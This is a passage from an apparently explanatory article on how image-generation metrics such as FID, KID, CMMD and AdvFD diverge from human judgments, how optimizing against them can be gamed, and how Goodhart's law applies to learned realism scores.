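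Nierula and colleagues then looked at the faces whose ratings didn't fit the FID of the version that made them. They identified three blind spots:

- Badly drawn glasses made faces from low-FID versions look fake, while well-drawn glasses made faces from high-FID versions look real.
- Irregular skin texture gave faces away but probably has little effect on the averages that FID compares.
- Some faces were coherent overall but looked subtly wrong, especially around the eyes.

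These weaknesses are plausible because Inception-v3 never learned to recognize faces. But FID describes a set of images, and even a good generator will sometimes produce bad glasses. One unconvincing face from the version with an FID of 4.68 doesn't show that the score was inaccurate for that version. A stronger test would compare two sets of faces with the same FID, one with good glasses and one with bad.

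The agreement between FID and people also has a limitation. The researchers kept a version only if its FID was lower than that of the last version they had kept, so lower FID always meant longer training. People may have been responding to improvements that merely coincided with lower FID. The experiment couldn't reveal a stage when the faces improved while FID got worse, or the reverse.

### How can generated images score better than photographs?

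On ImageNet, several generators now have better FIDs than real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* used the same software to compute FIDs against the training set for published systems and for the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. BAR-L builds an image from discrete codes. DDT-XL and LightningDiT, the other systems new to this table, are diffusion-type generators.

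| Images | FID | FDr^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| DDT-XL | 1.26 | 5.70 |
| LightningDiT | 1.42 | 4.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 1.42 | 5.45 |
| Drift-L (pixels) | 1.43 | 10.51 |

The validation photographs score 1.68 rather than zero because they are different pictures from the training photographs. Part of that score is sampling bias, perhaps 0.6 if photographs behave like LlamaGen's images. The other 1.1 or so would then reflect a real difference between the two sets, perhaps in how people selected or processed the photographs.

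A generator learns from the training set, so its images can come closer to that set's averages than a separate collection of photographs does. Suppose a feature averages 1.00 on the training photographs, 1.10 on the validation photographs and 1.04 on generated images. The squared difference from the training average is 0.0100 for the validation photographs and 0.0016 for the generated images. The generated images score better on this feature even if every one of them has a flaw that Inception doesn't detect.

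Researchers also choose guidance strengths and checkpoints by FID, whereas nobody tuned the validation photographs. And matching means and covariances doesn't require realistic images at all. *What FID Hides* (2026) optimized the pixels of 512 images to match these statistics. The result was visual noise, but its FID of 24.7 was better than that of real photographs held out for comparison. (FIDs from so few images are much higher than usual.)

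A score below 1.68 is therefore less remarkable than it sounds. A fresh sample of training photographs might score roughly 0.6, a harder target that none of the systems in the table reaches.

On FDr^6, however, every generator in the table scores at least three times as high as the validation photographs. BAR-L's high score comes from four of the six feature sets, with ratios of 3.29 in DINOv2, 4.20 in MAE, 5.98 in CLIP and 6.60 in SigLIP2. It beats the photographs in the other two, Inception (0.61) and ConvNeXt (0.78). FDr^6 also orders the generators differently from FID. Drift-L and LightningDiT have almost the same FID, but Drift-L's FDr^6 is more than twice as high.

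### Do people still prefer the photographs?

In the same paper's preference study, voters favored the generators trained on several Fréchet distances over their original versions. The study also compared three generators with validation photographs, using the same unlabelled grids of nine images. People chose the photographs more often than images from the most popular generator, pMF-H after training on three feature spaces. That generator had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the photographs, and an FDr^6 of 1.89, lower than that of any system in the table above.

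This is good evidence that an FID below 1.68 doesn't make a generator's images as convincing as photographs. A preference test arguably favors generated images more than a real-or-fake test does, because a generated image can be sharper or better composed than an ordinary snapshot, and people may prefer it even if they suspect it is fake.

However, the grids may have made the comparison harder for the generator. Stein and colleagues criticized another study, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), for showing people sets of images, because one bad image can decide the vote for the whole set. If each image had a 10% chance of an obvious defect, 61% of nine-image grids would contain at least one.

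The paper also says that, in general, people can clearly distinguish current generators' output from photographs. That is probably true, but a vote on three generators doesn't establish it for every system in the table. Repeating Stein and colleagues' test on BAR-L, RAE-XL and REPA-E would show how far people's error rates are from 50%. In the 2023 test, the highest error rate for any ImageNet generator was 33.0%.

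### Text-to-image generators

FID has a further problem with text-to-image generators. Researchers usually take captions from a collection of photographs, generate an image for each caption and compare the results with the original photographs. A user may prefer a polished picture, but FID measures how closely the generated images resemble those photographs.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models, using captions and images from the web. People preferred version 3.5, the newest, but version 1.5, the oldest, scored better on both FID and DINOv2 distance. DINOv2's better features evidently didn't help here, perhaps because the newer model's images look less like ordinary web pictures.

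*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* shows that whether FID improves or worsens as images get better can depend on the reference photographs. It tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. As the images improved, FID fell when measured against either of two collections of faces, but rose when measured against ImageNet or against COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of varied captioned photographs.

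The paper attributes this to how tightly each reference set clusters in feature space. Faces are all fairly similar, so a more realistic face is usually closer to the others. In a varied collection, FID depends more on covering the whole range, and the extra steps can reduce coverage. The density of the reference set accounted for 71% of the differences in trend using Inception features and 83% using DINOv2 features, though a pattern across six datasets could easily have other causes. ImageReward is also a learned metric, so these results show only that two automatic metrics disagree, and people might not have agreed with either.

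Some text-to-image evidence supports FID. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) compared metrics with human votes from PartiPrompts Arena, where people choose between images made from the same prompt. FID and DINOv2 distance each had a correlation of 0.70 with the votes, slightly below the 0.73 of the paper's own metric, which takes the prompt into account. In a separate comparison, FID and DINOv2 distance both had an accuracy of 86.7%, close to the 88.9% of HPSv2, a metric trained on human preferences. So FID can order text-to-image models reasonably well for some combinations of models and prompts, but users can't tell from the score whether theirs is one of them.

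### Where do FID and people agree?

FID agrees best with human judgments when the differences in quality are large. On CIFAR-10, the generators in Stein and colleagues' study had FIDs from 1.79 to 48.29. The five with FIDs above 17 had human error rates of at most 20.6%, while the other eight had error rates of at least 33.6%. Even among those eight, whose FIDs were all below 4.5, the rank correlation was about 0.83. This might be because CIFAR-10's images are too small to show much of the detail Inception misses. FID is also useful for catching outright failures, such as the untrained one-step use of JiT-L.

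FID also works fairly well within one training run, as the CGS-GAN faces suggest. Many researchers use it this way day to day, and this use doesn't require FID to rank unrelated architectures correctly.

Over a longer period, falling FIDs have come with visibly better images. On ImageNet, Stein and colleagues measured an FID of 7.94 for BigGAN (2018), 4.75 for a guided version of ADM (2021), and 2.80 for the later DiT-XL/2. The human error rates rose from 15.8% to 26.9% to 28.6%. StyleGAN-XL doesn't fit this trend. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of progress in AI, arranged the best generated faces by year and found that by 2018 they were good enough that people had trouble seeing further progress.

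When the images are already good, people may not be able to see a difference in FID. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) trained a one-step generator to imitate EDM, a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times to generate each face. The two models had different FIDs, but 30 people who compared ten pairs of large grids of faces found it hard to see a meaningful difference.

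A large gap in FID doesn't guarantee a visible difference either, if something other than the generator causes it. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) rotated a set of satellite images, which have no natural upright position. Their FID rose from 2.09 to 36.51, but people's accuracy in judging them fell by only about 3 percentage points, from 97.13% to 94.05%. By comparison, the human error rates for Projected GAN and InsGen differed by 13.5 points, although their FIDs were identical.

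## Do other feature networks, or a judge that keeps learning, prevent gaming?

FID scores differ from human judgments often enough that researchers have proposed many replacements. Some keep the Inception features and compare them with a different formula, while others change the features too. AdvFD, a training method from Gao and colleagues, keeps updating a feature network while the generator trains. None of these remedies detects copying, because a generator that outputs its training images matches the training set whatever features and distance are used. They differ in how well they resist other kinds of gaming.

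### A different distance in the same features

Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which dates from 2018, compares images in pairs. It is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), defined as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, $y$ and $y'$ are those of two generated images, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two feature vectors are. If both sets have the same distribution, pairs within a set are as similar on average as pairs across sets, and the result is zero. KID uses the kernel $k(x,y)=(x^\top y/2048+1)^3$. Multiplying out the cube gives products of up to three features per image, so KID compares third moments as well as the means and covariances that FID uses. Its usual estimate has no sampling bias, so it can come out slightly negative for two very similar sets.

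The third moments didn't help against class resampling, which lowered KID by an even larger percentage than FID in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' face experiment.

Monge Inception Distance, the proposal of *MIND*, compares whole distributions. It picks a random direction $u$ in feature space and projects every image's features onto it, which gives one number per image. It then sorts the real numbers and the generated numbers, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and averages the squared gaps. Repeating this for $M$ directions and $n$ images per set gives

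$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\mathrm{sort}(u_i^\top X)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i^\top Y)_j\big|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The factor $3d$ only brings the values close to those of FID.

In the earlier example, a real feature has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, and a generator produces only the values 0.5 and 1.5. FID is zero. KID is zero too, because both distributions are symmetric and their third moments agree. The average squared gap between the sorted values is about 0.10, so Monge Inception Distance detects the difference. In the paper's tests, it also needed only 5,000 images to separate a generator's output from real photographs, while FID needed more than 10,000.

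The paper also attacks the metrics, starting with 4,096 copies of one image and giving each copy its own target in feature space. When suitably weighted, the targets have the same mean and covariance as the real features. Gradient steps then change each copy's pixels until its features are close to its target. According to the paper, these changes are invisible. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and Monge Inception Distance to 31.1%.

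Monge Inception Distance resisted the attack better, but it still fell by more than two thirds for a set of copies of one image. Such a set starts very far from a varied dataset, so even 11.2% of the starting FID may be a poor score. The paper attributes the better resistance to Monge Inception Distance being zero only when two distributions are identical. That can't be the whole explanation, because MMD with a Gaussian kernel has the same property and fell to 12.2% of its starting value, nearly as far as FID. The attack also targeted only means and covariances, so following the gradient of Monge Inception Distance itself would presumably lower it further.

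*What FID Hides* reports a harsher test of KID. Its noise images, which had a better FID than held-out photographs, had a KID of $-5.2\times10^{-5}$, compared with $8.6\times10^{-6}$ for the photographs. By KID, too, the noise was at least as close to the reference as the photographs were, although nobody had optimized it for KID.

The paper's own metric, ZID, did separate the noise from the held-out photographs. ZID pools the real and generated images and measures how similar the images are within each set. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to find what similarities would arise by chance. It does this with three measures of similarity and combines the results into one score, where higher means a larger difference. The held-out photographs scored 0.86 and the noise scored 17.2, which was higher than any of 499 shuffles of the noise comparison.

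ZID can also indicate the kind of error. If generated images resemble one another more than real ones do, the generator lacks variety, and if they resemble one another less, its output is too scattered. By this measure, DiT-XL/2's output was too scattered without guidance and lacked variety under strong guidance. FID rises in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. In small samples, FID can also move the wrong way. When the researchers shrank the spread of real features by different amounts, FID gave the more severe loss of variety a worse score in only 27 of 100 comparisons, compared with 64 for KID and all 100 for ZID.

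A better distance still can't detect anything the features leave out. Suppose Alfarra and colleagues' attack had worked perfectly, so that each image of static had the same Inception features as some photograph. FID, KID, Monge Inception Distance and ZID would then all give the static the same score as those photographs, because they use only the features. Their formulas differ only in how much of the feature distribution an attacker has to match.

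Class resampling is harder still to prevent this way. Correcting the share of images with seat belts brings the generated features closer to the real ones, so an accurate distance in Inception features should fall, and the kernel distance that covers all the moments did fall. The complaint is that Inception's features give seat belts too much weight, and only changing the features can fix that.

### Different features

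Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, changed the features and the distance together. Their metric, CMMD, takes features from a large version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, and compares them by MMD with a Gaussian kernel:

$$\mathrm{CMMD}=1000\cdot\mathrm{MMD}^2,\qquad k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\cdot10^2}\right).$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical feature vectors and falls toward zero as the distance between them grows. The factor of 1,000 only makes the values easier to read.

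They tested it on Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each image over many iterations. One version ran all 32 iterations and the other stopped after 23, which made its images visibly worse. Both used the same random seeds and the same 1,633 prompts, and three people compared each pair of images.

| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
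| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

This is a clear failure of FID and KID. It is weaker evidence for CMMD, because a random choice between two models would be right half the time. Two further experiments support CMMD. It improved steadily over Muse's refinement iterations, while FID got worse. When the researchers added increasing noise to the compressed codes from which a decoder builds images, CMMD got worse with each increase, while FID improved over the first few.

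Jayasumana and colleagues attribute FID's flaws to both the Inception features and the assumption that they are Gaussian. The features probably matter more, since Stein and colleagues found that replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance hardly changed how generators ranked. CLIP features have also exposed inflated scores for Projected GAN, which learned from an ImageNet classifier. In the *BRICS* (2023) comparison, it had the best FID and Inception Score but the worst Fréchet distance in CLIP features.

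CLIP also has gaps. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on X-rays and other medical images, argues that a network trained on everyday pictures lacks the knowledge to assess anatomy and disease. CLIP is also differentiable, like Inception, so switching to CLIP features helps only until someone optimizes for them.

In Stein and colleagues' study, the ordinary Fréchet distance agreed well with people's judgments when it was computed on DINOv2 features. Class resampling barely lowers this distance. Veeramacheneni and colleagues tested it alongside their own wavelet distance on generators of faces, farm fields and satellite images. Each pair below compares Projected FastGAN, which learned from an ImageNet classifier, with a generator that did not. DDGAN is a hybrid of a diffusion model and a GAN.

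| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Wavelet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 685.9 | 1.388 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | DDGAN | 7.64 | 199.8 | 0.408 |
| FFHQ faces | Projected FastGAN | 4.11 | 593.1 | 0.651 |
| FFHQ faces | StyleGAN2 | 4.28 | 420.3 | 0.312 |
| Farm fields | Projected FastGAN | 4.68 | 171.6 | 1.442 |
| Farm fields | DDGAN | 26.23 | 232.9 | 1.357 |
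| Satellite | Projected FastGAN | 8.96 | 424.9 | 0.755 |
| Satellite | DDGAN | 23.62 | 404.7 | 0.115 |

Projected FastGAN has the lower FID on all four datasets, even though its celebrity faces are visibly more deformed than DDGAN's. The researchers counted Inception's top predicted classes for each set of images and found that Projected FastGAN's counts were closer than DDGAN's to those for the real celebrity photographs. This supports the suspicion that Projected FastGAN's discriminator passed on the right mix of ImageNet classes.

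In a further experiment, the researchers computed FID with an Inception network retrained on CelebA faces. DDGAN (3.15) and StyleGAN2 both beat Projected FastGAN (5.60), so Projected FastGAN's earlier advantage on faces didn't come from Inception's architecture. Retraining the network on relevant images is itself a remedy, but each kind of image would need its own network, and scores from different networks aren't comparable.

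On farm fields, the DINOv2 distance is lower for Projected FastGAN than for DDGAN, which the researchers consider the wrong result. They suggest that DINOv2's training set may contain no agricultural pictures, but the set isn't public, so outsiders can't check. This case is less clear than the one for faces, since the wavelet distance favours DDGAN by only 6% and FID strongly favours Projected FastGAN. DINOv2 is also slow, taking about 16 minutes for 50,000 images at the speeds the paper measured, compared with a minute and a half for FID and under half a minute for the wavelet distance.

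The wavelet distance avoids the question of training data by using no trained network. It replaces each block of 2×2 pixels with four numbers: an average and the horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. This turns an image into four images of half the width and height. Doing the same to each of those, for four rounds in all, gives 256 small images called packets, each of which holds detail at particular scales and orientations. The metric is the average of the Fréchet distances for the separate packets:

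$$\mathrm{FWD}=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\mathrm{FD}_p.$$

The seat belts and microphones that Inception recognizes have no special weight here, and selecting samples by ImageNet class doesn't lower the distance.

But the wavelet distance has a serious weakness, because it can be gamed even without gradients. The packets are weighted sums of pixels, so their means and covariances depend only on the means and covariances of the pixels. If someone fitted a single Gaussian to the pixels of a photograph collection and drew random images from it, those images would have a wavelet distance of zero, apart from sampling error. For a varied collection, they would be smears of colour with no recognizable objects. The wavelet distance is useful as a second check on generators that nobody has tuned for it, but it would be a poor training objective.

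*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found that the reference photographs still influence the score with other feature spaces and distances.

### Which feature directions carry the score?

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, don't replace the Fréchet distance but split it into parts. Let $T(x)$ be the generated point paired with the real point $x$ in the best pairing of the two fitted Gaussians. The Fréchet distance is then the average of $\|x-T(x)\|^2$, and the share belonging to one direction $w$ of length 1 is

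$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]=w^\top M w,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\big[(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^\top\big].$$

The shares add up to the whole distance over any complete set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that contribute most.

Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with COCO's captioned photographs as the reference, and measured an FID of 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of the FID, and the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. Together, these three of the 2,048 directions accounted for 30.3%, compared with about 0.15% if FID were spread evenly.

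To find out what the directions represent, they wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each description, then took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as that concept's direction. The largest direction mostly matched simplicity of composition, with Stable Diffusion's pictures shifted toward simpler, single-subject scenes than COCO's photographs. The second direction mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings. The third fitted none of the 24 concepts well, but it partly matched ImageNet classes for food, including Dungeness crab and mashed potato.

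The names for these directions are approximate. A combination of the concept directions reproduced the largest direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74, which covers about 55% of its squared length, and the food classes covered only 16% of the third. The main result also held in DINOv2 features, where the largest direction again matched simplicity of composition and accounted for 14.0% of the distance.

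This helps explain why FID on COCO gets worse when Stable Diffusion runs for more denoising steps, even though the images score higher on ImageReward, the model of human preferences. Two thirds of the increase in FID between 15 and 50 steps lay along the composition direction. More steps made the scenes simpler and so less like COCO's, but a simpler scene is not a defect in an individual image.

The decomposition could also help detect gaming. If a generator's FID fell by 2 points and nearly all of the fall was along directions for ties and seat belts, readers would have good reason to doubt that the faces had improved. Lee and Kim's case studies don't include gamed images, so this use is still untested. The decomposition also couldn't reveal a flaw that Inception's features don't capture.

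### How does AdvFD work?

The metrics described so far all use fixed features, so an optimizer can keep searching for changes that lower the distance without improving the images. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with FD-loss, which trains a generator on Fréchet distances in frozen feature spaces. They designed AdvFD to add a feature network that changes during training.

1. Start with a finished generator and three frozen networks: Inception, MAE and SigLIP, which learned from images and text. Add a trainable copy of Inception, the adversarial encoder.
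2. Generate a batch of images and compute their Fréchet distance from real images in each frozen feature space and in the adversarial encoder's features.
3. Update the generator to lower the three frozen distances plus a small multiple of the adversarial one. The multiple is 0.10 for JiT generators and 0.05 for pMF.
4. After every second generator update, hold the generator still and update the adversarial encoder to *increase* its own distance between real and generated images.
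5. Repeat for 125,000 generator steps.

If the generator learns to add a texture that lowers the frozen distances, the encoder's updates can strengthen whatever features respond to that texture. The generator then has to remove the texture to lower the adversarial distance. The encoder learns slowly. It is not used for the first 1,000 steps, and then its weight in the loss rises gradually over the next 4,000.

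Step 4 has an obvious loophole. Multiplying all the encoder's features by 10 multiplies the Fréchet distance by 100 without revealing anything new about the images. Gao and colleagues close it by whitening, which rescales the features so that real images always have a mean of zero and, almost exactly, a covariance equal to the identity matrix:

$$\bar\psi(x)=\big(\psi(x)-\mu_r\big)\,(\Sigma_r+0.001\,I)^{-1/2}.$$

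Here $\psi(x)$ is the encoder's output for image $x$, written as a row of numbers, and $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are its mean and covariance on real images. Suppose a feature has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 on real images, and 0.8 and 0.3 on generated ones. Whitening subtracts 1.0 and divides by 0.5, so the mean and standard deviation become 0 and 1 on real images, and −0.4 and 0.6 on generated ones. The distance between the two is $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$. If the encoder multiplies the feature by 10, whitening divides it by 5 instead of 0.5, and the distance stays at 0.32.

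Whitening also magnifies features that barely vary among real photographs, so an unusual artifact can count heavily. The added 0.001 keeps this magnification below about 32 times. Training collapsed when the adversarial encoder was not whitened, and JiT-B reached an FID of 10.69 instead of the 0.79 it reached with whitening.

The adversarial encoder works much like a GAN's discriminator, since both keep adapting to the generator's current mistakes. But while a discriminator gives each image a single number for how real it looks, AdvFD's encoder gives each image a list of numbers, and a fixed formula compares their means and covariances over many images. A generator that repeats one flawless picture would therefore have the wrong covariance. The frozen networks also keep training steadier than adversarial training alone would. When Gao and colleagues instead added PatchGAN, a discriminator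 that judges small patches, to FD-loss, FID improved from 1.00 to 0.90, but the average distance in three other feature spaces rose from 8.45 to 8.90.

### Did the gains carry over to other networks?

Those three other feature spaces are ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which AdvFD doesn't use in training. The next table gives the average ratio in the three frozen training spaces and in the three held-out ones. Real validation photographs have a ratio of 1. The training averages are calculated from the paper's averages for all six spaces and for the three held-out ones.

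| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | Training spaces, FD-loss | Training spaces, AdvFD | Held-out spaces, FD-loss | Held-out spaces, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 2.61 | 1.81 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

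For JiT-L, the held-out average fell by 41% and the training average by about 20%. JiT-H shows the same pattern. Gaming would produce the opposite, with most of the gain in the training spaces, so this is good evidence that the adversarial encoder corrected errors that the frozen networks had missed. The held-out gains for pMF-L and pMF-H were only 5% to 7%, probably because those generators made decent images in one step to begin with and FD-loss had done them less harm. (For pMF-B, the smallest pMF generator, the paper's table gives the same held-out average, 4.49, for both methods, although the text reports an improvement.)

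AdvFD reduces JiT-H's specialization to the training networks, but a large gap remains between the two kinds of feature space. In the spaces used for training, JiT-H's images after AdvFD are closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs are, with a ratio of 0.67, but in the other three spaces the ratio is 2.93.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether an extra network would help if it didn't learn. When they froze the extra Inception copy, JiT-B's FID rose to 1.62 and its held-out average to 8.71. This suggests that the learning matters, but the control is flawed. By the same arithmetic, the average in the frozen training spaces rose from 2.61 to 13.33, so the run was failing at its own training objective. A stable run with a fourth frozen network would be a fairer comparison.

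The adversarial encoder worked best when it started from a pretrained Inception, with a held-out average of 6.03. Starting from random weights gave 7.63, and starting from MAE or SigLIP gave about 7.4. Gao and colleagues suggest that MAE and SigLIP are less sensitive to fine textures and local artifacts. Their own demonstrations of hacking also used Inception features, but they attribute the danger to keeping the features fixed, whatever the architecture.

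AdvFD slows training but adds no computation when generating an image. The experiments cover only ImageNet classes at 256×256 pixels, and the paper lists higher resolutions, text prompts and video as untested. It reports no human ratings. Its evidence for better images is selected samples, which look cleaner than those from FD-loss, and distances measured in other networks.

The adversarial encoder can't replace FID as a public metric either. It adapts to one generator's errors, so two generators trained with AdvFD end up with different encoders, and their adversarial distances aren't comparable. Researchers still need a fixed metric to compare generators across papers, and a fixed metric can be gamed.

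### How does a held-out metric wear out?

The easiest safeguard against gaming is a held-out metric, one that nobody used to train or select the generator. A generator that exploits a quirk of Inception won't necessarily score well on a metric that uses DINOv2 features. This safeguard works only until people start using the held-out metric to choose between generators.

Suppose 10 generators differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the held-out metric's errors are typically the same size. On average, the generator with the best score will appear about 2.2 points better than the mean but be only 1.1 points better. With 100 generators, the winner will appear 3.5 points better and be about 1.8 points better. The winner's average error grows from 1.1 to 1.8 points, even though nobody has trained on the metric. Generating new images doesn't remove this error, because it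 comes from what the network doesn't detect.

The effect can build up across a whole field. Other laboratories copy the winning architecture, guidance schedule and training features, including whatever inflated the score, and then select again among their own variants. Lee and Kim write that a metric such as FID "defines" progress as well as reporting it, since researchers use it to choose architectures, samplers and settings. The same would happen with any metric that replaced FID.

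Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 distance in 2023 as a better measure than FID. By 2025, several leading generators were learning from DINOv2 features, so the distance is no longer a fully independent check on them. When FDr^6 was introduced in 2026, three of its six networks were already in use as training objectives.

The held-out average in AdvFD's results may also have become a slightly less reliable test. Gao and colleagues' main JiT experiments use an adversarial weight of 0.10 and a pretrained Inception encoder, which gave the best held-out average in their own tests on JiT-B. These settings also gave the best FID and FDr^6, so the held-out average may not have determined the choice. The effect is small compared with the gain, since even the worst weight they tried gave a held-out average of 7.34, well below FD-loss's 8.45. But if a later paper tried dozens of variants and kept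 the one with the lowest average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, those networks would no longer be held out.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly image metrics become unreliable this way. Researchers could test this by scoring several years of published generators with a network that none of their makers could have used. If the older generators kept their order but recent ones dropped in the ranking, the established metrics would have become unreliable. Competition organizers can prevent the problem by choosing the final network after entries close, as the Kaggle dog contest's organizers did.

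Human raters are the best final check, because a generator can't follow the gradient of their judgments and they are unlikely to make the same errors as a particular network. They are too expensive to use at every step. Jayasumana and colleagues used 4,899 ratings to compare two versions of one model, although a few dozen would have been enough to show a preference of 92.5% to 6.9%. Ratings can also become less reliable if a laboratory keeps choosing whatever wins the vote, since people who compare single pictures won't notice a loss of variety. Human ratings are therefore best saved for the end, after automatic metrics have ruled out weaker candidates. For AdvFD, about 500 votes between the two versions of JiT-H would estimate people's preference to within about 4 percentage points.

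## What follows for optimizing toward any learned realism score?

People judge images too slowly to give feedback at every training step, so anyone who trains a generator for realism needs a learned judge. The problems with IS and FID could recur with any such judge, for reasons that don't depend on Inception-v3:

1. A frozen judge, a scoring network that stays fixed while a generator trains against it, discards some information about images.
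2. An optimizer exploits this whenever doing so improves the score more cheaply than making better images does.
3. Some of the discarded information matters to people.
4. Enough optimization pressure therefore separates the score from realism.

### How secure are the premises?

Inception-v3 certainly discards information, since it reduces the 268,203 pixel values of an image to 2,048 features. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* claims that every representation discards information, and suggests that all six networks in FDr^6 miss some visible flaws. But people discard information too, and few could tell two patches of static apart, so a metric that discarded exactly what people ignore would be ideal.

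A change that the scoring model can't detect leaves the score the same, so optimization doesn't favor it. Problems arise from changes that affect the model and human viewers differently. The model may respond to something people ignore, such as the faint pattern that makes a classifier label static a "container ship". A change may also improve the score through one property while damaging another that the model doesn't detect, as when training on FID gave some generated dogs a second head.

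Gradient descent can also improve images and exploit the metric at the same time. Suppose moving a generator's weights in one direction produces better heads and lowers FID by 0.2 per unit, while moving them in a second, independent direction adds a meaningless texture and lowers FID by 0.5 per unit. Gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its slope, so each direction's contribution to the fall in FID is proportional to its slope squared, which is 0.04 for the heads and 0.25 for the texture. Better heads therefore account for about 14% of the fall. pMF-B showed a similar pattern when it was trained on FID. Its images moved closer to photographs in all six feature spaces, but by far the most in Inception's.

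How easy it is to exploit the score, compared with improving the images, depends on what the optimizer may change. Alfarra and colleagues could change the pixels freely, and they got good scores from noise. Real improvement is easier for a generator that already draws recognizable objects.

Good evidence supports the third premise, including Jung's badly broken faces with a high IS and the ImageNet generators that FID and people rank differently. But exploiting a realism score doesn't always damage anything people value. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted a face generator's samples, FID fell by two thirds and the faces looked about the same.

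The conclusion can therefore mean that the score overstates an improvement, or that images get worse as the score gets better. The premises support the milder claim better than the stronger one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measured score $M$ is the true quality $G$ plus an independent error $\xi$. If both follow bell curves and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score $m$ is

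$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mu_G+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,(m-\mu_G).$$

With equal variances, half of any lead in the score comes from higher quality, on average. Harder selection wastes effort but never lowers expected quality. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality, extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. The highest scores then belong to candidates with extreme errors and ordinary quality, while better candidates score somewhat lower, so $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top scores.

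Which case applies depends on the candidates being scored. FID varies by a percent or two between training runs of one recipe, and extreme scoring errors are unlikely there. But if the candidates are all possible arrays of pixels, they include images of static that Inception-v3 classifies with near certainty, and following a gradient leads directly to them.

### A misplaced optimum and a non-unique one

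Real ImageNet photographs have an IS of about 230 to 250, depending on the software, and the maximum is 1,000. A generator that reproduced the real distribution perfectly could therefore still raise its IS by moving away from it. In Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, the generator with the highest IS produces samples entirely outside the data. Because real images don't maximize IS, optimizing it hard enough must lead away from them.

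FID has this fault only slightly, if at all. Apart from sampling error, a perfect generator has an FID of zero, the lowest possible value, so changing it can't improve the score. But every other distribution with the same feature means and covariances also has an FID of zero, so optimizing FID may lead to the real distribution or to one of the others.

A set of 50,000 images at Inception-v3's input size has roughly 13.4 billion pixel values, while matching the means and covariances imposes only about 2.1 million conditions, which leaves a lot of room to vary the images. The noise images in *What FID Hides* had a better FID than held-out photographs, so a set of images can come close to meeting these conditions without containing a single recognizable object.

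The two faults need different repairs. A misplaced optimum needs a new target. For example, researchers could reward a generator for matching the IS of real photographs, 232, instead of maximizing it. The generator would no longer be rewarded for pushing its score toward 1,000, but many bad sets of images also have an IS of 232, so the optimum would not be unique. Fixing that requires features or distances that fewer wrong distributions can match, which Monge Inception Distance and the multi-network losses are meant to provide.

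Minimizing FID is a slightly wrong target in practice because FID compares generated images with a particular training set. A generator that scored a lower FID than photographs copied at random from that set would be matching the set's averages more closely than a random draw does, which has nothing to do with realism.

### The kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that cause this breakdown. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them. All four mechanisms occur with image metrics.

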